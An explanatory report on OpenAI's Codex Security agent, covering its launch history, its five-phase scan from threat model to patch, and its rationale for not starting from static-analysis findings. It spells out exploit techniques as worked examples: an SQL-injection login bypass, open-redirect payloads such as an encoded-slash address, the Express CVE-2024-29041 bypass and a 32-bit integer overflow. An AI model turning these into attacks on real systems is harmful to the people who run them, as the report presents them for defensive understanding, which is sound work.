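# Codex Security: OpenAI's Agent for Finding and Fixing Software Vulnerabilities

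## What OpenAI launched in March 2026

Codex Security is an AI agent from OpenAI. It searches source code for security flaws, runs code to check whether suspected flaws are real, and drafts repairs for a person to review. OpenAI announced it on 6 March 2026 as a research preview, a version that customers can use while the company is still changing it.

OpenAI first used the tool that became Codex Security on its own code. In October 2025 it began offering the tool to a small group of outside testers under the name Aardvark. In March 2026 the company built Aardvark into Codex, its general coding agent, renamed it Codex Security, and opened it to a much larger group of customers.

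### Who could use it

Customers connected a project stored on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and then used Codex Security through Codex web, the browser version of Codex. The first month was free.

Access came with the ChatGPT Pro, Enterprise, Business and Edu plans, although OpenAI's own statements differ on Pro. The launch post lists all four plans, but further down it promises access "over the coming days" only to Enterprise, Business and Edu. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the announcement of the private beta, carries a note of 6 March that also omits Pro. So do two launch-day reports, Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces Codex Security to help developers fix software vulnerabilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security*, published before the free month began, includes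 Pro, as does OpenAI's current help page, *Codex Security*. OpenAI most likely planned the launch around organisations, added Pro, a plan for individuals, at or just after the announcement, and corrected only one sentence.

A subscription alone may not have been enough to get access. In May, the product documentation, also titled *Codex Security*, stated that OpenAI managed access and that customers without it should contact their account team. The product was still a research preview in early December 2026. OpenAI now charges for cloud scans by the token, the small unit of text that a language model reads or writes, and existing customers have to opt in before paid use begins.

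Codex Security never changes a customer's code automatically, according to the help page. It proposes a patch, which a developer can turn into a pull request, the usual way programmers submit a change for colleagues to approve. Some early coverage overstated what the agent does on its own. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases AI Agent Security Tool for Research Preview* (2026) described it as proposing solutions "before fixing the bugs".

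### Vulnerabilities, findings and false alarms

Suppose a website has a staff directory. A visitor types a surname into a form, and a program looks it up in a database and shows the matching entry. The programmer took a shortcut and wrote the lookup to paste whatever the visitor types into the middle of a database command. This works for an ordinary surname, but a visitor who types a fragment of database language instead can change the command so that it returns every entry in the table.

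That is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone break a security property the software should keep. Here, the property is that a visitor sees one entry at a time. Programmers call this kind of vulnerability an SQL injection, after the language used for database commands.

A company can quietly repair the form if it exists only on that company's site. But if the form ships in a package that thousands of sites have installed, they all need a way to refer to the same flaw and check whether their version has it. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier that serves this purpose. For example, CVE-2025-32990, which appears on OpenAI's launch list, refers to a memory error in GnuTLS, a library for encrypted connections. OpenAI said more than 40,000 CVEs were reported in 2024. SiliconANGLE described the flaws OpenAI had found in open-source projects as severe enough for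 inclusion in the CVE database, but the database has no minimum severity, so readers can learn little about a flaw's danger from its CVE number alone.

The directory's code is stored in a repository, which holds the project's files and their history. Each recorded change to the files is a commit. The careless lookup entered the repository in one commit, perhaps years ago and perhaps among a few hundred harmless lines. Codex Security works mostly by examining commits. It checks new ones as they arrive, and when a customer first connects a repository, it also goes back through the history.

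Suppose a scanner reports the lookup line as a suspected injection. The report is a finding, whether or not the suspicion is right. The scanner also reports a second line, in a program that prints a nightly summary for each department. This line pastes a department name into a database command in the same way. The second finding is a false positive, because the name comes from a list of six that the programmer typed into the code, and no visitor can alter it.

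Nobody can tell the two findings apart from the reported lines alone, so sorting them takes a long time. Someone has to open the summary program, trace the department name back to its origin, possibly through several files, and check that no other route leads from a visitor to that line. Dismissing a false alarm properly can take longer than confirming a real flaw, because one working attack is enough to confirm a flaw, while dismissing it requires arguing that no attack would work. The same careless pasting on a page that only database administrators can open is also a real flaw, but it can wait because they can already read the whole table.

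In a hypothetical example, a scanner produces 200 findings, 10 of them real. If each takes half an hour to check, the team spends 100 hours checking them, 95 of those hours on false positives. The scanner's precision, the share of its findings that are real, is 5 per cent. If the code actually contains 20 vulnerabilities, the scanner's recall, the share of real vulnerabilities that it found, is 50 per cent. Reporting only the clearest cases usually raises precision and lowers recall.

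OpenAI presented Codex Security mainly as an answer to this sorting problem. The company wrote that most AI security tools flag low-impact findings and false positives, so security teams spend their time on triage, or deciding which reports deserve attention. It gave no figures on rival tools to support this, but it did report that the open-source maintainers it spoke to, who decide which changes enter a public project, complained of too many poor reports rather than too few reports. Sorting is also only part of the work. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* noted later in the year that a team with a possible issue still has to establish whether it affects their software, collect the evidence and get a safe fix into the code.

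### Agents, harnesses and the older tools

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. To let it work on a computer, engineers surround it with a harness, which consists of the instructions it receives, the tools it may call, some form of memory, and the control code that connects them. The model and harness together make an agent. For example, the model might output a request to open a file. The harness opens the file and returns its contents, the model responds with another request, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the harness stops it.

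Codex is an agent of this kind for general programming. OpenAI's *Codex security guide*, which covers how to run Codex safely and not Codex Security, describes the default permissions. Codex can read files, edit them and run commands inside one working folder without asking. It needs a person's approval to work outside that folder or to run commands with network access. The cloud version runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which code cannot reach the user's machine or unrelated data. Codex Security uses the same machinery, with a harness that directs the agent towards flaws an attacker could exploit.

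For the staff directory, such an agent might open the lookup code, notice the pasted text, and search the repository for every page that calls the code. If it found a public form among them, it could run a copy of the site in a sandbox, submit a hostile surname, and check whether the whole table comes back. For the nightly summary, it would find the fixed list of six departments by reading the code in the same way, and could dismiss the suspected flaw before anyone had to review it.

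Programmers had automatic ways of finding vulnerabilities long before language models. Static analysis checks source code against fixed rules without running the program. One such rule might be that text from a web form must pass through an approved cleaning function before it reaches a database command. The lookup line breaks this rule, and a static analyser would report it within minutes and again on every later run. A crude rule would also flag the nightly summary because it covers any pasted text, while a better one would trace the data back to its source.

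Fuzzing instead runs the program on random or slightly altered inputs, usually millions of them, and monitors it for crashes. It is very good at finding memory errors like those in GnuTLS. It might well find the directory's flaw too, since a stray quotation mark in the surname is enough to break the database command and cause an error.

Both methods struggle with another kind of mistake. Suppose the programmer repairs the injection, but the form still shows home addresses to every visitor when only the personnel office should see them. No general rule about database commands covers this, and nothing crashes. The code just doesn't do what the site's owners want. An agent that reads the rest of the repository may notice that every other page showing an address first checks who the visitor is, and that this page does not.

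OpenAI made this case for an agent from the start. It wrote that Aardvark looked for bugs as a human researcher might, by reading code, writing tests and running them, rather than relying on fuzzing or on software composition analysis, which checks a project's third-party components against lists of known flaws. The current help page says the same about fuzzing and about signature-based scanning, which looks for known patterns.

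A language model can misread code, two Codex Security scans of the same repository can produce different findings, and every scan uses paid computing time. A static analyser with a fixed set of rules produces the same findings each time it scans the same code, which helps a team check whether a problem has been fixed. OpenAI described Codex Security as a complement to established scanners and advised developers to keep using them.

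### The reason OpenAI gave

In its launch post, OpenAI links the product to a change in how people write software. Coding agents, including Codex, speed up development, which OpenAI says makes security review "an increasingly critical bottleneck". In testing reported in the Aardvark announcement, OpenAI found that about 1.2 per cent of commits introduced bugs. At that rate, a team making 1,000 commits a month adds about 12 bugs. If agents let the same team make 3,000, it adds about 36, with the same number of people to review them. This rough calculation counts bugs of every kind, most of which are probably no use to an attacker, and assumes that agents write neither better nor worse code than people do.

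The argument is plausible, but OpenAI published no measurements of review queues with it. The company also has an obvious interest, since it sells both the tool that speeds up writing code and the tool that checks the result. Axios reported that many security executives expect businesses to keep using several vendors rather than rely on one AI provider to both build and secure their systems.

By the summer, OpenAI was also describing a different bottleneck from the one in its launch post. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), a post of 22 June, stated that finding vulnerabilities had historically been the constraint, but that defenders now had more of them than they could handle and the hard part was patching. A tool that only speeds up review would make the patching problem worse, because it would add to the confirmed flaws awaiting repair.

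### What became of the name

Two months after the launch, OpenAI made Codex Security part of Daybreak, a larger security programme that it started on 11 May (Jungco, *OpenAI's Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*, 2026). According to its home page, OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the programme combines AI models, the Codex harness, Codex Security and products from partner companies.

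Codex Security became a family of tools. The March product, which runs on OpenAI's servers, became Codex Security cloud. A plugin let developers run scans on their own computers. By June, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security plugin changelog* (2026), the plugin could scan a folder of code with no version history, whereas the March product had required a GitHub repository.

Most recently, on 12 November, OpenAI presented two more products, according to *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026). Daybreak Red Team uses several agents to stage test attacks on web applications, and only selected customers could use it at the time. Daybreak Defense Factory analyses vulnerabilities and prepares fixes. It now also provides access to the original product, as the help page describes it as the plugin for running Codex Security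 cloud scans.

The names are easy to confuse. Daybreak Red Team is separate from Daybreak Red, which is a level of access to OpenAI's specialised cyber models. In September, OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* had already used "Defense Factory" for a general method of linking a company's existing security tools. OpenAI still uses the name Codex Security for the cloud service and the command-line tool, but in late November its product page, *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity*, listed the local plugin as the Daybreak Plugin.

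- October 2025: OpenAI announces Aardvark as a private beta.
- 6 March 2026: Aardvark becomes Codex Security, a research preview in Codex web.
- 11 May 2026: OpenAI launches Daybreak, which includes Codex Security.
- 22 June 2026: OpenAI updates the Codex Security plugin.
- July 2026: OpenAI releases the Codex Security command-line tool as open source.
- 12 November 2026: OpenAI presents Daybreak Defense Factory and Daybreak Red Team.
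- December 2026: the names in use are Codex Security cloud, Daybreak Defense Factory, Daybreak Plugin and Codex Security CLI (the command-line tool).

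## How one scan works, from threat model to patch

The product has been renamed several times, but the order of steps in a scan has changed much less. The agent first works out what the software has to protect. It then looks for places where that protection might fail, tests each suspected flaw, judges how serious it is, and writes a report. Repairs come after the report.

OpenAI's *Run a Codex Security scan*, the guide to scanning with the local plugin, divides this work into five phases and illustrates the result with Juice Shop. Juice Shop is a small online shop that the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes with deliberate flaws so that people can practise finding them. Customers can search for products, fill a basket, pay, and upload a file with a complaint.

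One of its best-known flaws is an SQL injection in the login form, like the one in the staff directory. A visitor can type a quotation mark in the email field to end the address early, followed by a condition that is always true and a symbol that makes the database ignore the rest of the command, including the password check. The database returns every account, and the shop logs the visitor in to the first, which belongs to the administrator.

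Juice Shop is a clear example but a weak test of the agent. Its flaws have public walkthroughs, which OpenAI's models have probably seen in training, and comments in the source code mark some of the vulnerable lines. A good result on Juice Shop is little evidence of how well the agent would do on a company's private code.

### Threat modelling

To start a scan, the user selects the whole repository or one folder and can add written guidance. OpenAI advises adding guidance only where it would change the review, for example by naming the inputs that an attacker controls. A team can also keep standing notes in AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents. OpenAI says the command-line package also accepts architecture documents, security policies and existing threat models.

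The agent uses this material to write a threat model, which covers assets, entry points, trust boundaries and security invariants. Juice Shop's assets include customer accounts, orders and saved payment cards. Its entry points, where outside data comes in, include the login form, the search box and the complaint upload. A trust boundary is where a request passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one, such as from a customer's browser to the shop's server. Security invariants are properties that must always hold. For example, nobody should get into an account without its password, and no customer should be able to open another customer's basket.

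The threat model can be short. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* includes a four-sentence sample for a service that changes account details. The sample lists the kinds of input the service accepts and the internal systems it relies on, then names three areas to review first: login checks, the handling of uploaded files, and trust between services.

This phase can fail because the agent has to infer the owners' intentions from their code. If every page that displays a basket lacks an ownership check, the agent may conclude that baskets are meant to be public. It also can't see facts outside the repository, such as which of the company's servers are open to the internet. The later phases rely on the threat model, so mistakes in it affect them too.

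### Discovery

With the threat model as a guide, the agent reads the code and collects candidates, suspected vulnerabilities it has not yet checked. According to OpenAI, the agent looks for two things. One is a path from a source, where an outsider's data enters, to a sink, an operation that the data could subvert. In the login flaw, the email field is the source and the database command is the sink. The other is a broken control, a check that is missing or faulty. If the shop displays any basket whose number appears in the request, without checking whose basket it is, customers can read each other's baskets even though no dangerous command is involved.

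Even if the code checks a value somewhere along the path, the agent still has to work out whether the check really limits the value. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include SAST* discusses this problem at length.

The agent can miss a flaw by never opening the relevant file or by misreading it. Each scan records which areas the agent reviewed and which it put off, so a user has some protection against unopened files. The record doesn't reveal misreadings, because a misread file is still listed as reviewed.

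### Validation

In validation, the agent tries to trigger each suspected flaw. The cloud service does this on a temporary copy of the repository in an isolated container, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the safety documentation for one of the models behind Codex, describes the container's network access as off by default, so an attack on the copy should not reach the real shop or its customers.

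For the login flaw, the agent might install and start the shop inside the container and try to log in with a wrong password, which the server should refuse. The agent would then send the hostile email address with any password. If the server opens an administrator's session, the attack works. The first attempt matters because a badly prepared test copy might let everyone in, and then a successful second attempt would not be evidence of the flaw.

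According to OpenAI's *Codex Security setup*, each finding's page in the cloud service shows the agent's validation steps and their output, along with code excerpts, the commit concerned and, where available, the data's path through the program. A developer can use this information to repeat the test instead of relying on the agent's report.

How much the agent can test depends on its environment. Juice Shop is easy to test because it starts with a single command and includes its own database. A bank's payment system might need a dozen other services and special hardware to run. Customers can configure an environment suited to their project, and OpenAI wrote at launch that this lets the agent test the running system and build working proofs of concept, which are small demonstrations that an attack succeeds.

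OpenAI's *Security Validation*, the agent's instructions for this phase, calls for targeted attempts to reproduce or disprove a flaw where feasible. If a necessary service is missing, or if the set-up would take far more work than the candidate flaw justifies, the agent may instead read the code to trace the data from the entry point to the dangerous operation. It notes what it could not confirm, which OpenAI calls a proof gap. The finding can still appear in the report.

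"Validated" can therefore mean different things. Not every reported flaw has been through a successful attack, though readers could easily assume so from OpenAI's current help page, which defines validation as an attempt to reproduce a flaw in isolation before showing it to the user. A finding backed by a recorded break-in deserves more confidence than one based on the agent's reading of the code, and reviewers have to check the validation method to know which they have.

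A test may fail because the flaw doesn't exist or because the agent set up the test badly. SiliconANGLE reported that Codex Security logs the suspected flaws that fail the sandbox test so that developers can look for real ones.

Tests can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose the agent directly calls one of the shop's internal functions with a very long product name, and the function crashes. If every page limits product names to 80 characters, no visitor can cause that crash.

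### Attack-path analysis

The agent next assesses whether an attacker could realistically reach the flaw, what the attacker would gain, and how severe that makes the flaw. Here it should find the 80-character limit and dismiss the crash or lower its severity.

The login flaw rates highly on every count. Anyone who can open the site can reach it without an account, and an attacker who succeeds gains the administrator's powers. The basket flaw is less serious because an attacker needs an account, which anyone can create, and learns only what other people are buying. In OpenAI's Juice Shop example, the page for a finding connects the relevant code to its entry point and gives the likelihood, impact, and any evidence against the finding.

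Severity depends heavily on the threat model. Suppose a different shop's server has an address that returns an invoice when given its number, without checking who is asking. According to a comment in the code, only the warehouse's computer uses this address. The agent accepts this and writes in the threat model that requests to the address come from a trusted machine inside the company network. It then finds the missing check, confirms the vulnerability, and rates its severity low, because an attacker would first have to break into the network.

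The comment was true when the programmer wrote it. The company has since moved the shop to a new hosting provider, and the new configuration, which is in another repository, passes every request from the internet to the server. Anyone can now ask for invoice 1, invoice 2 and so on, and collect the name and address of every customer. The code and the flaw are the same, but the severity should now be high. The agent could not have learned about the new configuration from the repository it scanned.

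### Correcting the agent

Someone who knows about the move can correct the threat model. In the cloud service, they open the repository's scan page, click Edit, and replace the sentence about the trusted machine with one stating that the whole server is open to the internet. OpenAI recommends editing the threat model first whenever findings miss the areas a team cares about or appear in places the team does not expect. Some users paste the text into Codex, discuss improvements with it, and copy the new version back.

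The edit affects future scans but does not by itself re-rate the invoice finding in an existing report. Plugin users also need to know which threat model they are changing. OpenAI's *threat model*, another part of the agent's instructions, distinguishes a model for a single scan from the repository's shared one, and saving the single-scan version does not update the shared one.

The user can also change the finding's severity. OpenAI wrote at launch that Codex Security can use such changes to refine the threat model and make later scans more precise. If the user raises the invoice finding from low to high, the agent might treat the invoice address as more exposed and check similar addresses more closely.

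Changing a finding's severity gives the agent less information than editing the threat model. The user might have raised the rating because the server is public, or because invoices are especially sensitive in that business, and these reasons have different consequences for the next scan. If a team lowers ratings merely to clear its queue, the agent may wrongly rank similar flaws lower in future. OpenAI has not explained in detail how it turns a changed rating into a changed threat model, so a team would do well to reread the threat model after correcting several ratings.

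### The report

In the last phase, the software checks that the results have the required structure and produces a readable report. For the plugin, the report comes with separate data files for the scan's settings, findings and coverage. Users can export the findings as a spreadsheet or in SARIF, a standard format for exchanging code scanner results.

OpenAI recommends first checking the target, the version of the code and the scan area, then which parts the agent reviewed and which it deferred, and then the findings. Otherwise, a reader could mistake an empty findings list for a clean result. If the agent deferred the payment folder and found nothing elsewhere, the list would be empty even though the payment code hadn't been reviewed.

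The reviewer examines the evidence for each finding and dismisses the finding if the evidence does not support the claimed attack. The cloud service also offers a changing list of the ten most critical issues in a repository, alongside a full table that users can sort and filter. The short list saves time, but a flaw rated too low, like the invoice flaw, may never appear on it.

### From a finding to a patch

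A standard fix for the login flaw is to send the email address to the database separately from the command. The database then treats everything the visitor typed, including any quotation marks, as an address. The fix changes a line or two of the shop's code.

OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings* describes how the plugin produces a patch. After the user accepts a finding and asks for a patch, the agent tries to reproduce the flaw again and writes the patch without changing the user's working copy of the code. According to Tessl's *fix finding*, a published copy of the agent's instructions, the agent develops the patch in a separate copy and puts the code change and its test into a single diff file. When the user decides to apply the patch, the agent checks that the code is still the version it wrote the patch for, then applies exactly the changes the user has seen.

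The test that comes with the patch is a regression test, a small program that developers keep and rerun to catch an old mistake if it returns. For Juice Shop, it would submit the hostile email address and check that the server refuses it. The test should fail on the old code, where the server lets the visitor in, and pass on the repaired code. A test that passes on both would not detect the flaw if someone reintroduced it. OpenAI says that if the agent cannot safely create a reliable test, it should record the proof gap.

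A patch that refused every login would block the hostile address too, so the agent also checks that legitimate behaviour still works, tries variations of the attack that might get around the fix, and runs the project's relevant existing tests. For the login form, it might confirm that a customer with the right password can still log in and that the patch also blocks a slightly different hostile address.

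These checks share a weakness because the same agent usually writes both the patch and the new test. If it has misunderstood what the shop should do, both may contain the same mistake, and the test will pass anyway. The project's older tests offer some protection because people or other tools wrote them for different reasons. OpenAI's instructions also require the agent to ask before guessing a product policy. For example, the shop's owners, not a test, must decide whether support staff should be able to open a customer's basket.

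The reviewer reads every changed file and should reject broad rewrites, unrelated tidying and anything that weakens another protection. After a successful verification, a person still decides whether to close the finding, giving a reason, or leave it open. The patch then goes through the team's normal review before anyone merges it into the main code. OpenAI also recommends running Codex's general code review on these patches to catch new bugs. That may help, but a second check by the same company's models is not fully independent.

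In its guide, OpenAI tells users who have scanned a whole repository not to request fixes for every finding in one task. For automated build pipelines, however, it describes a single run that scans a proposed change and tries to fix everything it finds. One change usually contains few flaws, so the amount of work per task may be similar. But in the pipeline, the agent writes patches before a person has accepted any of the findings, though people still decide whether to merge the patches.

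### Cloud scans, local scans and pull-request reviews

Customers can use these methods in several forms, which differ mainly in how much code the agent examines and when.

| Form | What the agent examines | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud scan | A connected GitHub repository, as a whole or commit by commit | After the customer sets it up, then as new commits arrive |
| Standard local scan | A repository or one folder | When a user starts it |
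| Deep local scan | The same area, several times over | When a user starts it |
| Pull-request review | A proposed change and the code that directly supports it | On request or automatically |

When a customer sets up a commit scan in the cloud, the agent starts with the newest commits and works backwards through a period the customer selects, called the history window. OpenAI says this first pass takes a few hours, or longer for large repositories or long windows.

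The length of the window could affect what a commit scan finds. If a programmer wrote the flawed login code six years ago and nobody has changed it since, a six-month window contains no commit to that code. The agent may still come across it while examining a newer commit that uses it, but this isn't guaranteed. A full-repository scan doesn't depend on when the code last changed. In May, OpenAI described the cloud product as scanning commit by commit, while the current help page lists both kinds of scan.

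Daws (2026), in *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits*, reported on 30 September that OpenAI had expanded the cloud service with "always-on" security that reviews commits and prepares fixes. Aardvark already monitored new commits in 2025. Despite the "always-on" label, OpenAI pauses paid scans when the customer's funds run out.

A standard local scan goes through the five phases once. OpenAI's *Run a deep security scan* recommends starting with a standard scan, then running a deep one for a more thorough and less variable result. In a deep scan, as described in skills.sh's *Deep Security Scan*, a published copy of OpenAI's instructions, several workers independently run a complete standard scan of the same code, and a coordinator combines their findings.

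Repeating a scan helps because the agent doesn't find the same flaws every time. If each scan independently has probability p of finding a flaw, then k scans have probability 1 − (1 − p)^k of finding it at least once. If p is 50 per cent, three scans have an 87.5 per cent chance of finding it.

The real gain is probably smaller. Suppose a repository has ten flaws, and the agent always finds five of them and always misses the other five. A hundred scans would find the same five flaws as one scan. Workers that use the same model are likely to miss some of the same flaws. Repeated scans also create more chances for false positives, so the accuracy of the combined list depends on how well validation removes them. Deep scans can also take a long time. According to OpenAI, the command-line package lets users limit the discovery phase to a set number of hours, up to 96.

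A deep scan cannot replace a review of a single change. OpenAI's *Review code changes for security* describes a narrower scan for that purpose, in which the agent reads every changed source file and the code that directly supports it. Developers can run this scan on their own computers, even on uncommitted changes. It looks for problems that the change introduces and doesn't attempt a general audit. If someone adds a second login page to Juice Shop that uses the old database command, the agent should read that command as supporting code and may catch the flaw, but it has no reason to look at the complaint upload.

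On GitHub, a developer requests such a review by commenting on the pull request. Teams can also have reviews start automatically, either when someone opens a pull request or each time someone uploads new commits to it. OpenAI notes that anyone who can see the pull request can see the findings posted there. In a public project, this includes potential attackers. The risk is small while the flaw exists only in the proposed change, but a comment describing an older flaw in the supporting code could reveal a way into software that people already use.

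### What has changed since Aardvark

In October 2025, OpenAI described Aardvark's work in four stages: analysis, commit scanning, validation and patching. Aardvark read the full repository to produce a threat model, compared each commit with the repository and the threat model, tried to trigger suspected flaws in a sandbox, and attached a patch to each finding. Codex wrote the patches and Aardvark scanned them.

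Most of this process remains. Attack-path analysis is now a separate phase, although Aardvark also assessed whether attackers could exploit a flaw and how severe it was. The plugin's reports now cover what the agent did not review as well as what it found. Plugin users also accept a finding before asking for a patch, while the cloud service still proposes a patch after validation. The plugin's order makes more sense for users with many doubtful findings, because a polished patch can make a false alarm look convincing.

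The phases have become less strictly separate. Version 1.0.1 of the plugin's scanning instructions, *Security Scan*, required the agent to keep the phases distinct and run them one after another. In a later version, reproduced in skills.sh's *Security Scan*, one agent does an independent general audit while the main agent maps the repository's security boundaries. The agents then investigate questions about the code in parallel and validate the findings once. OpenAI's user guide still lists the five phases in order. The independent audit may reduce the damage from a poor threat model, because an agent that starts without the map can notice things the map leaves out. The audit cannot supply missing facts about the outside world, so it would not have helped with the invoices.

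OpenAI has also replaced the models. Aardvark ran on GPT-5. By May 2026, Jungco reported, OpenAI was using GPT-5.5 and two variants for Daybreak. In July, according to the blog post *OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner*, the newly public command-line tool scanned code with GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model.

The model that runs a scan depends on the form of the product. Users of the local tools can choose among supported models. OpenAI does not name one model for the cloud service, but the service includes Daybreak Blue, a level of access that OpenAI describes as covering "supported general-purpose models" for defensive work. In August, these included GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Cloud scans therefore most likely run on a recent general-purpose model, which OpenAI can replace without changing the product's name.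 If a customer sees more findings in November than in June, the cause may be worse code, a better threat model, or a different AI model.

During validation, the agent has to write small attacks to test flaws. OpenAI normally screens cybersecurity requests to prevent misuse, which can also block legitimate defensive work like this. Daybreak Blue removes this screening, although the model itself still refuses some requests.

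OpenAI also has models trained specially for cybersecurity, most recently GPT‑6 Cyber, introduced on 5 November. It has not said that cloud scans use this model, and specialised training does not necessarily make a model better at this job. In August, OpenAI reported an internal test in which agents searched repositories with known vulnerabilities, built demonstrations and wrote reports. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model at the time, scored lower than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thought this was because the specialised model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

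## Why OpenAI did not start from static analysis reports

Codex Security starts its search for vulnerabilities from the code and does not use a static analyser's findings in that search. OpenAI explained why in *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026), published ten days after the launch. Companies that buy an AI security agent often already have a static analyser and a long list of findings that nobody has had time to check. An obvious alternative would have been to give the agent that list and have it separate the real flaws from the false alarms.

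### How static analysis follows data

A static analyser that looks for injection flaws needs a list of sources and a list of sinks. *Argus* (2026), a paper on rebuilding static analysis around AI agents, defines the job as building both lists and then finding every flow of data from a source to a sink. In the staff directory, the analyser marks the surname as untrusted at the source, follows it through assignments and function calls, and reports a flaw if the mark reaches the sink, which is the database command. The analyser removes the mark if the surname passes through an approved cleaning function on the way.

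Static analysis tools differ in how far they trace data through a program. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) compares three common ones. Bandit checks the syntax of Python programs, Semgrep searches for code using rules that resemble it, and CodeQL turns the code into a database and traces data across functions.

All of them have to approximate what the program does, because they never run it. Suppose the directory calls `store.find(surname)`, and a settings file determines at start-up whether `store` is the real database or a harmless test copy. An analyser may report flows that never happen if it allows for both, or miss the real one if it follows only the version it can identify. OpenAI mentions similar trouble with callbacks (functions passed around for later use) and with frameworks that control which code runs next.

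*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four static analysers, five tools that combine language models with program analysis, and two general coding agents on 265 known vulnerabilities and 24 current open-source projects or modules. It attributed 36 per cent of CodeQL's false positives mainly to losing track of data as it passes between functions or files, and another 20 per cent to paths that conditions in the code rule out. In one project, gpac, CodeQL issued 6,345 warnings about pointers that might be null. Of these, 4,827 concerned functions that never return a null pointer when used as the project intends.

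OpenAI objected that, even without these approximations, tracing a path through the code would not show whether the checks along it work.

### A redirect that passes its check

After a login, many websites send the visitor back to an address contained in the link. If the site accepts any address, an attacker can send out a link that starts at the trusted site and leads to a fake login page. Programmers call this an open redirect. In OpenAI's example, a site checks the address against a pattern before decoding it, then redirects the visitor. The post gives no sample addresses, but simple ones can show the mistake.

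Suppose the check accepts addresses that begin with one slash, such as `/basket`, which is a page on the same site. It rejects addresses that begin with two, such as `//evil.example`, because browsers read what follows two leading slashes as the name of a new site. The attacker sends `/%2Fevil.example`, where `%2F` is an encoded slash.

1. The check finds one slash followed by a percent sign, and accepts the address.
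2. The program decodes the address, which becomes `//evil.example`.
3. The browser goes to the attacker's site.

Decoding the address before checking it would stop this attack but still let through `/\evil.example`, because browsers treat that backslash as a second slash. A sounder fix is to parse the decoded address as a browser would and check its hostname against a list of permitted ones.

A static analyser can trace this path easily, but it is hard to decide how its rules should treat the check. If they count it as cleaning, the analyser removes the mark and reports nothing. If they don't, it reports the flaw but also every redirect that correctly decodes the value before checking it. A specialist could catch the flaw with a rule that restores the mark whenever a program decodes a value it has already checked, but someone has to think of that rule and of similar ones for other transformations.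 The example therefore shows a weakness in ready-made rules more than a limit of static analysis.

OpenAI also wrote that the hardest vulnerabilities "usually aren't dataflow problems", and cited missing permission checks and skipped workflow steps as examples. It gave no figures for how often this is the case.

### The flaw in Express

OpenAI cited a real case, CVE-2024-29041, an open redirect in Express, a framework for building web servers in JavaScript. According to *CVE-2024-29041 Detail*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), Express encoded the address after the application had checked it. OpenAI's example also has a transformation after the check, but it decodes rather than encodes.

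Suppose an application permits redirects only to `shop.example`, and an attacker supplies `https://shop.example\@evil.example`. A standard parser treats the backslash as a slash and identifies the site as `shop.example`, so the check passes. Encoding then changes the backslash to `%5C`, so everything between the two slashes and the `@` now counts as a user name, and the browser goes to `evil.example`.

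The NVD entry describes this as a bypass of "a properly implemented allow list", so the application's programmers may have made no mistake. An agent that read only their repository would see a correct check and an ordinary call to Express. It would have to read Express's code too to discover the flaw. Once the flaw was published, a tool that checks a project's components against lists of known flaws could find affected versions without reasoning about addresses.

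GitHub rated the flaw medium, at 6.1 out of 10. In March 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of it, according to MITRE's *CVE-2024-29041* (2024). Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2024-29041* (2024) reports that the repair took three releases: the first contained an initial fix, the second restored a feature that the fix had broken, and the third handled the bypass better. That history supports OpenAI's view that such mistakes are hard to reason about. It does not show that Codex Security would have found this flaw, and OpenAI did not claim that the agent had tried.

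### Slices, fuzzers and a solver

OpenAI described several ways the agent tries to break a check. It can extract the smallest piece of code needed to test the check and write a "micro-fuzzer" for it. In the redirect example, that piece is the check and the decoding step, perhaps a dozen lines that run without a server or a browser. The fuzzer searches for an address that the check accepts but that begins with two slashes after decoding.

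A fuzzer's success depends on which addresses it tries. If it picks each character at random from the 95 printable ASCII characters, only about one address in 41 million begins with a slash and an encoded slash. If it builds addresses from ten pieces, two of which are `/` and `%2F`, one in 100 does. An agent that has read the decoding step has reason to include those pieces. The fuzzer also has to check the right property. If it looks only for two forward slashes, it will never report the backslash.

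For other questions, the agent can use z3, a solver that finds values satisfying a set of conditions or proves that none exist, though it may do neither on hard problems. OpenAI said z3 was especially useful for integer overflows, which happen when a result is too large for the space the program set aside for it.

Suppose a program reads how many 4-byte items it will receive and calculates how much memory to reserve for them. It stores the result as a 32-bit number, which can be at most 4,294,967,295. Larger results start again from zero. An attacker says there will be 1,073,741,825 items. These need 4,294,967,300 bytes, but the stored result is 4,294,967,300 − 4,294,967,296 = 4. The program reserves 4 bytes, enough for one item, and writes the second item into memory that belongs to something else.

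The agent can ask z3 whether there is any 32-bit number n for which

(4n mod 2³²) < 4n

z3 might return 1,073,741,824, the smallest number that causes an overflow, which makes the stored result 0. If the program rejects orders of more than a million items, the agent adds the condition n ≤ 1,000,000, and z3 proves that no permitted number causes an overflow. A fuzzer would have to try every permitted number to prove this.

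The proof applies only to the formula. If the agent assumes 64-bit arithmetic but the customer's device uses 32 bits, z3's proof may be valid and still miss a real overflow.

Program analysis used solvers before coding agents did, and some research tools combine program analysis with language models. LLMDFA, which Li and colleagues tested, can use the z3 solver to check whether data could travel along a suspected path. In Codex Security, the model decides when to use a solver and what to check with it.

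### OpenAI's three objections

OpenAI accepted that existing findings can help with narrow, well-known kinds of flaws. But it expected a scanner's list to cause three problems for an agent meant to discover vulnerabilities.

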